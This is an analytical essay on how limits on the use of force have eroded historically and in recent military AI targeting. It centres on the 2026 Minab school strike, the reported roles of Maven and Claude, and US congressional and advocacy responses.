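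In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons but thought France could develop "partially autonomous" ones under conditions. NATO updated its AI strategy in July 2024 but kept its flexible wording on human judgement, according to The Cove. By late 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had launched. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters.

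None of these governments has openly abandoned human control, and the wording of their rules has stayed fairly stable. But the wording is so loose that its stability is weak evidence that practice has not changed.

### Erosion or overdue updating

Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the directive needs clearer definitions, not an overhaul. For example, it is unclear which of its categories apply to AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps on their own and propose courses of action to a commander. Autonomy may also come to reside in a network of systems rather than in any one weapon. Tan also wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly an operator must define a target group, so that troops know what to do when a tank formation scatters.

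CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the updated directive could cover a program like Maven for the first time, which would strengthen the limit. Rewriting a rule is therefore not evidence of erosion by itself. Rewriting made both the prize rules and the ban on gas more precise.

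Horowitz also finds "a lot more continuity here than change" in NSPM-11 and notes that the Pentagon had already announced the update of the directive. Horowitz helped write the earlier policies, so may be inclined to see continuity, but as a former Biden official has no obvious reason to flatter the Trump administration. Horowitz expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because soldiers do not want equipment that fails. That reasoning holds for many failures, but the Patriot record shows that an army can tolerate a dangerous system for years if it seems to work. Horowitz also thinks Congress should put the central role of human judgement into law, which suggests some doubt about leaving it to the Pentagon.

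The case for erosion rests more on the Pentagon's actions than on the directive's wording. The Pentagon used to say whether its review had been needed, and now it won't. It changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public. It also told suppliers to give up their own limits and punished one that refused. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that even basic facts about the AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, including their safety, remain hidden. Each of the Pentagon's decisions has a plausible justification, such as military secrecy or the need for dependable suppliers, but all of them make it harder for outsiders to notice or stop a change in practice.

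American leaders still promise more human control than the written policy requires. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Trump told Time magazine in April, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," according to Good Morning America (2026). Such promises show that leaders think the public expects a human decision, and critics can hold leaders to them. But Allied leaders also kept promising precise bombing in 1945, so such promises are weak evidence of how carefully anyone examines a target.

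If the Pentagon publishes the new directive, it should be easier to choose between the two readings. Keeping both stages of the senior review and extending the rules to targeting software would support Tan and Horowitz's reading. It would point to erosion if the directive broadened exemptions, made waivers easier to get, or let the commanders who want the weapons approve them.

### The five signs

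The government limits military AI by requiring human judgement over the use of force, backed by senior review, while companies refuse to supply it for certain uses.

| Sign | US government policy | Company limits |
|---|---|---|
| How often actors crossed the limit | Unknown, because the Pentagon no longer discusses reviews | Google and OpenAI withdrew or narrowed theirs; Anthropic kept two |
| How they justified it | By speed, foreign rivals and new technology | By the need to support democracies and national security |
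| Whether others objected | Some senators, campaigners and privacy groups | Many Google employees in 2018; later, mainly outside critics |
| What written rules required | "Appropriate" human judgment, with wider exemptions since 2023 | Flat bans at first, then narrower or vaguer terms |
| What crossing it cost | No known penalty | Little; the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits |

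The companies' limits have clearly eroded. Their bans were voluntary and only a few years old, which may explain why the companies dropped them so easily. The government's response to Anthropic then gave every other supplier a reason not to restore them. The evidence about government policy is more mixed. The policy's main phrase has remained in place since 2012, but it was loose from the start, and the changes most likely to affect human control are in documents the Pentagon has not published.

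## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the response to it

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air war against Iran. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the war, while the Pentagon's dispute with the company was still unresolved. On the first day, at least one American missile mistakenly hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. No earlier event came as close to a clear warning about AI in targeting. Senior American officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed, but people still disagree about how much it contributed to the mistake.

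### Maven and the first day of the war

Maven, the targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, as Newsweek (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one target every 86 seconds and more than twice Israel's daily rate in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza.

Military staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. American forces in the Iran campaign reportedly used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Maven counts as a decision-support system,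 not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks.

The rate of attack doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Many people work on a target list at once, and the United States had kept files on Iranian military sites for years. Analysts may have studied some of the 1,000 targets for weeks and others hardly at all.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Futurism, the New York Times's sources described a more modest job, which was to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

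These accounts may describe different parts of the same process. Armed forces use language models to search and summarise intelligence and to draft courses of action. A model doing that work could move a site up a list without checking whether the site was still military. The 1,000 targets that the software suggested are also easy to confuse with the 1,000 that American forces struck, and nobody has published how far the two lists overlap.

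### From naval base to primary school

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images studied by The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post (published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) show how the school became separate from the base.

| Date | What happened at the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base share one compound |
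| 2013–2016 | A barrier goes up between them, and the building gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An American intelligence analyst flags the changes |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the other buildings |
| 28 February 2026 | American missiles hit the school |

Anyone could have found the school online, because it had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites. But it stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation that was still in use, and American databases continued to list the school as a Guard facility.

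The reports agree that some Americans had noticed the change, but differ on what happened to the information. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst's 2019 note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, similarly reports that analysts' observations never reached the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes warnings that the United States ignored. The difference matters for deciding who was responsible, because ignoring a warning would be a bad decision rather than a failure of badly connected computers.

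The weapon is less disputed. Just Security describes at least three hits by Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children and 14 teachers. The figure of about 120 in several press reports covers only the children.

### What the government and the companies have said

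President Trump at first disputed that the United States was responsible. On 10 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, and a White House spokesperson promised that the Pentagon would publish a full report. The next day the press learned that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) describes this finding as directly contradicting Trump, who told a reporter, "I don't know about that."

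The full report has not appeared. An American admiral told Congress in May that the inquiry was nearly finished and had been "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). That description is hard to reconcile with the satellite images, which show the school behind its own wall. According to Amnesty International USA, Trump later said that the strike was not done "on purpose" and referred questions to Hegseth.

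An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school's site. The military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 26 November, almost nine months after the attack, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, according to Newsweek.

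Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. If he is right, Anthropic could not tell what its model had done in the deadliest known mistake of the war, even though it had risked its government business to keep two limits on the model's use. Those limits would probably not have applied to the strike, because neither ruled out software that helps people choose what to bomb.

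### Why the cause is hard to assign

Every detailed account of the strike includes the outdated database, and that kind of error is older than AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the official American explanation, planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that site. An officer working slowly and carefully from the wrong entry for Minab could have chosen the same building without Maven.

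Semafor's sources therefore blame people rather than AI. They note that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Their account is a reasonable but partial defence of the software, because computers are good at spotting differences between images, and the new walls and entrances were visible from space. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the military had a system that could act on the old entry within minutes but had not made sure that a person or machine would check the entry first.

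Officials told The New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error," regardless of how the target was selected. That explanation would fit any mistake by any system that needs a person's approval, so it can't show how much the software contributed. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, but a human can make the final decision with very little review, as B., the Israeli officer, did when he approved names in 20 seconds.

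Speed better explains why nobody caught the mistake than why it existed. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. With another day, someone might have looked at a recent photograph. But the database had been wrong for years before the war, when there was no time pressure.

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. That argument applies directly here because the United States chose when the war would begin. Surprise on the first day is a good reason to hurry against ships and missile launchers, which can move once the bombing starts, but it is a poor reason to hurry against a building that had stood in the same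 place for more than a decade.

Commanders and civilian leaders had also weakened some of the safeguards. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that in 2025 Hegseth dramatically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians. Shortly after the war began, he complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that get in the way of winning (Michigan Public, 2026). These choices show what the leadership valued, but they don't prove that a larger office would have examined this building.

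An accurate database, an automatic image comparison, a slower first day or a stronger review office might each have saved the school, so everyone involved can truthfully point to a failure somewhere else. Palantir can blame the data, and the people who kept the database can blame the officers who did not check it. To weigh these claims, outsiders would need to know what Maven displayed, who approved the target and how long they looked at it. The Pentagon's investigators may know, because they interviewed service members involved in the strike, but their report has not been released.

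The deaths at Minab are undisputed, but the strike has a serious weakness as a warning event because people who think AI is making armies careless and people who think the military needs better software can both cite it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. An advocate of more automation could reply that a program checking every target against the previous week's satellite images would have prevented the strike.

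### Hearings and the call for a moratorium

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Four months later, lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Scholars of air defence had been making that point for years, but it was now part of a congressional debate about a particular attack.

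The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement published two weeks after the attack, had already treated the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

In June governments met in Geneva for informal UN talks on military AI. For that meeting Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until governments had met several conditions:

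- Targeting systems may not rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered in violation of human rights.
- People must keep meaningful control, which includes working at a speed and scale that the human mind can manage.
- No life-and-death decision may become automatic in practice, even if a person formally approves it.
- Users must be able to predict, explain and trace what a system does.

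The groups also want governments to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force.

This proposal goes much further than Directive 3000.09, because it would stop Maven and Lavender from being the basis of an attack. But its central phrase will cause arguments, because an officer who reads an AI summary and then studies the photographs could say that the photographs were the basis of the decision. A moratorium would also have left the incorrect entry about Minab in the database. Depending on how governments interpreted the moratorium, it might have discouraged the automatic image comparison that could have exposed the error.

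In its briefing, Human Rights Watch worries most that the standard of civilian protection may gradually decline as governments accept less human judgement and treat a program's probabilities as a substitute for a legal assessment. Besides Iran, its examples include the tools Israel used in Gaza and Project ASGARD, a British prototype that was presented during a 2025 exercise as able to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. It also argues that armies are using AI before testing it properly, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to how a system will behave in the next.

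### The Senate committee's rules

The strongest attempt to change American law came in the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI describes this bill as one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with a long set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of the text of these rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also used parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

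According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the old phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough information to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

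The record-keeping rule would have been the most useful of these after Minab, because investigators could have traced how an old database entry became a target. The shutdown requirement would probably have made no difference, since people would have had no reason to stop an attack on a site they believed was a naval base. The repository would have included the strike only if it counted as a failure. Palantir could say that a program that read its database correctly had worked as designed, which is what the Pentagon said of Aegis after the Vincennes disaster.

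The draft flatly bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is close to a bright line, and members of both parties had proposed the same ban in 2023. The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to address in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to launch but still rely on a target list that software had produced, roughly as the officers who approved the attack on Minab did.

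In other respects the draft favours the technology. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them. It also relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, just as the administration was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Where the bill stands

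The war in Iran, which prompted many of the questions, also delayed the bill. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war, even though their own members had written most of its AI rules. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, and most Democrats voted against it for the same reason, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification law.

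On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 defence bill, which runs to 4,110 pages. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, but that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. The bill was not law as of the evening of 8 December, but it will probably pass in some form, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961.

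A provision that a Senate committee approved in June may not reach the final text, because House and Senate negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wanted. The part on research in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships and a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance units. Those sections concern the machines' capabilities rather than the decisions that people must still make.

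### Rules and practice before and after the strike

The limit at stake in Minab was the duty to check each target before attacking it.

| Sign | Before the strike | By early December 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often forces crossed the limit | Unknown | Unknown, with the inquiry unpublished | Unclear |
| How they justified it | By promising that people make the decisions | By the same promise, and by calling the strike a mistake | Little change |
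| Whether others objected | Mainly specialists and campaigners | Many lawmakers, UN investigators and human rights groups | Towards restraint |
| What written rules required | "Appropriate" human judgment over weapons | The same, with looser targeting doctrine and stricter rules only proposed | Away from restraint, except in the proposals |
| What a breach cost | No known penalty | No known penalty | No change |

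Most of the steps that took effect after the strike moved away from restraint, including Maven's permanent funding, the revised targeting doctrine and the president's order to adopt AI faster. Efforts to restrain military AI consisted of letters, hearings, a call for a moratorium and a bill that had not become law.

The evidence does not establish that the strike caused the loosening, or that it had no effect. Work on the doctrine and the dispute with Anthropic that shaped the president's order had both begun before the war. The proposed ban on AI nuclear launches was also already three years old, and the campaign for human control was older. The strike may have helped persuade Republicans on the Senate committee to accept the Democrats' text, or they may have accepted it because so much of it was already Pentagon policy. The rules might also have loosened further without the strike.

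The Senate committee voted for a provision restricting Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon released its investigation of the Minab school strike, two inquiries into civilian deaths in Yemen, and unedited videos of American attacks on boats.

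## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases differ too much to fit a single story of steady decline. A month after a U-boat torpedoed the Sussex in 1916, an American threat had made Germany change its orders to submarines. Nine months after the Minab strike, no government had put comparable pressure on the United States, and outsiders still did not know how officers had checked the target.

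| Case | How clear the limit was | What drove each step | How visible breaches were | Main shocks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Clear: stop, search, save the crew | Reprisals, then strategy | High, since ships sank | Lusitania, Sussex | Restored in 1916, abandoned in 1917 and again from 1939 |
| Bombing of cities | Clear promises, elastic "military objectives" | Retaliation, inaccuracy, doctrine | High, but governments misled their own publics | Guernica, Rotterdam, the Blitz | Collapsed, then became an explicit ban in 1977 |
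| Poison gas | Full of gaps in 1899, simple from 1925 | Reprisals and the search for a gas that worked | High for lethal gas, lower for tear gas | Ypres, Halabja, Ghouta | Collapsed, rebuilt, now weaker for tear gas |
| Weapons that pick targets | An older habit, with no written rule | Fast missiles, then jamming | Low, except after accidents | The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns | Eroded against missiles, partly restored; unproven for drones |
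| Target lists in Gaza | Definite but secret rules | The attack of 7 October and demand for targets | Low, mostly through anonymous soldiers | 7 October itself | Limit on civilian deaths loosened; extent of checking disputed |
| Government and company rules | Vague for the government, clear at first for companies | Foreign rivals and the government's buying power | Public wording, secret use | The dispute with Anthropic | Company limits eroded; government record mixed |
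| Minab | A duty to do what is "feasible" | Speed and old data | Deaths visible, decisions hidden | The strike itself | More objections, but no tighter rules in force |

A limit's clarity alone did not decide whether it held. The 1936 submarine rule was among the most exact of these limits, but it failed within four years, during the Second World War. The simple ban on gas mostly held in that war. The older cases differ more clearly from the recent ones in how easily outsiders could see a violation. In Gaza and Minab, outsiders could count the dead, but they could not tell from a ruined building whether the cause was a careful decision, a careless one, or a policy of accepting mistakes.

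### Retaliation

Retaliation drove many of the older steps. Germany answered the British blockade with submarine attacks, Britain used chlorine after Germany had used it at Ypres, and Britain bombed Mannheim after Germany bombed Coventry. Each reprisal gave the other side a new grievance. But some steps had other causes. The US Navy had prepared its order for unrestricted submarine warfare before Japan attacked, and the American air force firebombed Tokyo because its earlier bombing methods had failed.

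None of the recent cases is a reprisal in this sense. Israel came closest when it loosened its rules within hours of the Hamas attack, but it was not responding to an enemy's use of targeting software. American officials justify faster adoption partly by pointing to what foreign rivals are building. An army can respond to a rival's weapon before the rival has used it, so there may be no breach for anyone to condemn.

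Fear of retaliation can also protect a limit, as it did with gas in Europe. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security*, doubt that this fear is enough to explain why armies held back. They list wars in which nobody used gas even though the enemy could not have retaliated with it, including those in Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Their list is useful evidence only about lethal gas, because American forces used tear gas widely in Vietnam.

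Retaliation would do little to protect human control. An army can detect a gas attack, but it cannot tell that its enemy has cut the time for reviewing targets from an hour to a minute. If it found out and responded by cutting its own review time, the victims would mostly be civilians.

### Redefinition

Governments can also keep a rule and change what its words cover. Admiral Stark did this with "strategical areas", and Allied officials did it with "military target". The American ban on assassination is a more recent example. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and President Reagan's 1981 order forbade "assassination" without defining it.

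Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most governments, including the American one, publicly condemned targeted killing, and those that practised it did not admit it. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) describes how the United States then began killing terrorist suspects with drones and called this self-defence. Officials stretched the legal tests for self-defence, such as how imminent an attack must be, to cover the killings. Some scholars think politics drove this change and the drone was only a tool. Bode replies that the politics and the technology cannot be separated, because drones promised precise attacks at no risk to American troops. But drones had been available for some time before 2001, so the technology alone was not enough.

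The old ban on targeted killing has shrunk but not disappeared. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, international lawyers argued fiercely over it. Bode concludes that targeted killing has become more acceptable against suspected terrorists but not against state officials, and that only a few governments do it regularly. Many other governments have said nothing, which some lawyers read as consent. Bode thinks their silence only adds to the uncertainty.

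*How Norms Die* places the weakness inside democracies. It argues that limits on force last best among professionals who have some protection from politics and expect to act consistently for years, but that a frightened public lets politicians override those professionals in the name of the public interest. This explanation fits American policy after 2001 better than it fits Stark's order, which professionals themselves prepared.

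The political scientists Panke and Petersohn link a norm's precision to whether it is redefined or dies. When a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders and circumstances change, a precise norm dies because people cannot reinterpret it to fit. Vague norms survive the challenge, at least in stable circumstances. The submarine rule roughly fits the claim about precise norms, although it revived on paper. The Pentagon may never need to abolish its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the wording is vague enough to reinterpret.

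A rule can also become a mere procedure, as Goddard and Larkin found with precision bombing. An army could similarly come to treat a recorded approval as proof of human control, regardless of what the person who gave it knew.

### Practice that sets a standard unannounced

Redefining a limit requires someone to argue about words, but armed forces can also set a standard without argument by getting used to a weapon, as they may have done with automated air defences.

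Habits in a missile battery's control room can shape what officers and diplomats expect. Lawyers easily miss this influence because the habits don't create customary law, which requires states to follow a practice widely and accept it as law.

The older cases fit this mechanism poorly, because armed forces broke existing rules on submarines and gas and argued about it in public. The prize rules predated the submarine, and the first ban on gas shells came before any useful gas shell existed, although Bode and Huelss (2022) say in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that governments regulated both weapons only after armed forces had used them. Patriot fits much better, because its automatic mode became routine without a public decision to accept the risk. In Gaza, officers reportedly stopped checking Lavender's results after it had mostly proved correct, but they also had permission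 to stop.

A long-standing military practice can still be banned, though states may later abandon the ban. Bode notes that the debates over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions can be seen as debates about a lack of human control. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and armies laid mines for decades before most governments agreed to a treaty banning the anti-personnel kind in 1997. Fear of Russia has since led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave that treaty.

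### The culture of armed forces

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares British and German limits on submarine warfare, bombing and gas. The comparison is unusually fair because governments had condemned all three as inhumane, thought them militarily important, and wanted to limit them when the war began. The limits on submarine warfare and bombing failed, while the limit on gas held.

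Legro focuses on accidents because each kind of warfare produced incidents that one side could have used as a reason to escalate. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought war inevitably produces random mishaps, which explains why accidents happen but not why their consequences differ. Security dilemma theory predicts escalation when each side fears a surprise attack and gains by striking first. Traditional theories of organisations predict that armed forces will push for escalation almost everywhere, since they want freedom of action and prefer to attack.

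Legro argues that a service's response to an incident depends on how it believes wars should be fought. If a weapon fits those beliefs, officers stress the enemy's guilt, use the incident as propaganda and point out what they could gain by escalating. If it does not, they acknowledge when an incident was accidental, hold back provocative news and try to reassure the enemy. Britain's air force, which had believed in strategic bombing for twenty years, bombed Berlin the night after the probably accidental raid on London. Armies that had neglected gas had little reason to look for an excuse to use it.

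The American cases are harder for this theory to explain, because the submarine order of 1941 and the firebombing of Tokyo both went against the doctrine of the service that carried them out. Legro's comparison does not include the United States, so these cases do not refute its findings. They suggest that culture is better at explaining what a service prefers than what it does when its preferred method fails or is unavailable.

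Legro advises leaders who want restraint to manage the beliefs of their armed forces as well as technical controls and agreements with other countries. By that reasoning, the new Autonomous Warfare Command could treat a fatal malfunction as a fault to fix, while another service treated it as a reason to stop. Soldiers' dislike of unreliable weapons would instead encourage restraint.

### The shifting baseline

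The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people inside an organisation can lose sight of a limit. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights. Because those shuttles came back safely, NASA gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that people had mostly followed the organisation's procedures instead of knowingly breaking them. Patriot's near misses in 1991 had a similar effect, and the Army came home confident in the automatic mode.

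In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh studied how one decision makes a later one more likely, even when people who accepted the first would have opposed the second. One cause he identifies is the tendency to ignore small changes. The first decision may also make the next one cheaper, change what people think is right, or strengthen a group that wants to go further. A targeting system that every American command already uses makes it cheaper to automate another step, even if everyone remembers the original limit.

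Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an army requires an officer to review each target for 20 minutes, and each revision of its instructions cuts that time by 20 percent. If observers object only when a single revision cuts the time by more than 25 percent, they never object, even though the review lasts only 20 × 0.8ⁿ minutes after *n* revisions.

| Revision | Review time in minutes | Cut from the previous version | Cut from the original |
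|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | None | None |
| 1 | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 8.2 | 20% | 59% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20% | 89% |

After ten revisions the officer has about two minutes, and nobody has objected. The observers would have protested if the army had cut the time from 20 minutes to two in a single revision. They would also have protested at the second revision if they had applied their 25 percent test to the original 20 minutes.

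With a fixed floor of 10 minutes, observers do not need to remember earlier versions. The army crosses the floor at the fourth revision, and anyone who knows the review time can see it, but the floor is useless if the army keeps its review times secret. The army can also cut the review almost in half before reaching the floor, and 10 minutes may be far too long for a missile and far too short for an apartment building.

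The cuts can stop or reverse, although the example assumes that they continue. The German navy loosened the limit one stretch of sea at a time in its orders of 1915–16, until the Sussex crisis reversed them. The US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire after the deaths of 2003. In both cases, someone with the power to impose consequences objected.

Several of the most destructive changes were large single steps. Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, Stark ordered it within hours of Pearl Harbor, and Israeli commanders raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept on the day of the Hamas attack. The shifting baseline explains the growth of automatic air defence and the spread of gas much better than these decisions. Earlier small steps may have made the large ones easier to imagine or carry out, but war and the hope of a quick advantage gave leaders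 the motive.

### Public support when rivals build the weapons

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries in 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 17 percent were unsure and 75 percent of the rest were opposed. That is about 62 percent of everyone polled. Survey experiments test how firm this opposition is by giving randomly chosen groups different information.

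In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans, including military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he used her survey as the starting point for an experiment. He asked some participants to assume that the weapons would protect American troops, or would work better than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). These assumptions do limit what the experiment can show, because in a real debate people would dispute whether the weapons had these benefits.

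In a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz also reported finding that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that America's adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a later study of 2,500 Americans, found an effect in the same direction, with support rising when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. The study attributes this to concern for security, but an ally's weapons are not much of a threat. People may also want their country to keep up, or may find a weapon more acceptable once others have it. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people can want their government both to build the weapons and to negotiate limits on them.

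The enemy's identity seems to matter less. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether autonomous weapons would face a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that this had no significant effect, while information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people in similar ways across the four countries. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

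*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the broadest recent survey, though not an experiment on rivals. It asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous killing. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI generally were also more favourable, perhaps because they thought their country could not risk falling behind.

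Jungherr and colleagues collected their data in January 2026, before the war with Iran. Their results suggest that public concern is concentrated on machines that kill without a person's approval. Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, still require that approval, however little time the person has to give it. Public opposition may therefore restrain a government that announces a fully autonomous weapon, but do little to stop a government from shortening its reviews. None of these surveys shows how people would react if a rival's autonomous weapons were killing their country's soldiers.

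### The case against erosion

Percy and Sandholtz argue that scholars go wrong when they study each norm alone. Norms belong to larger structures, so governments that break or narrow one norm usually leave enough of the structure in place for it to recover. In their view, a norm dies only when the activity it governs disappears. The recovery of civilian protection after 1945 supports this argument, and the norm of human control similarly draws on older duties to verify targets and hold commanders responsible. But by this standard almost no failure would count as the death of a norm. The argument gives good reason to expect norms to recover over decades, but little reason to expect them to protect people during a war.

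Dispute can also strengthen a norm, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory suggests that it may weaken the norm of human control. They expect fewer disputes about a precise prohibition, such as "no gas", than about an abstract rule that requires people to act. Human control is an abstract rule that requires commanders to understand, decide and supervise. It will probably attract constant dispute, which in their account is one of the conditions that weaken a norm.

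The balance of power may matter as well. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the outcome of older disputes over privateering and the slave trade depended on the challengers' relative power, whereas the outcome of modern disputes depended more on whether states saw international institutions as fair. In the UN talks, two of the leading military powers resist a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but neither openly rejects human responsibility. Dispute can also strengthen a rule only if people can read it, so although it may have improved Directive 3000.09, it could not improve a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon never published.

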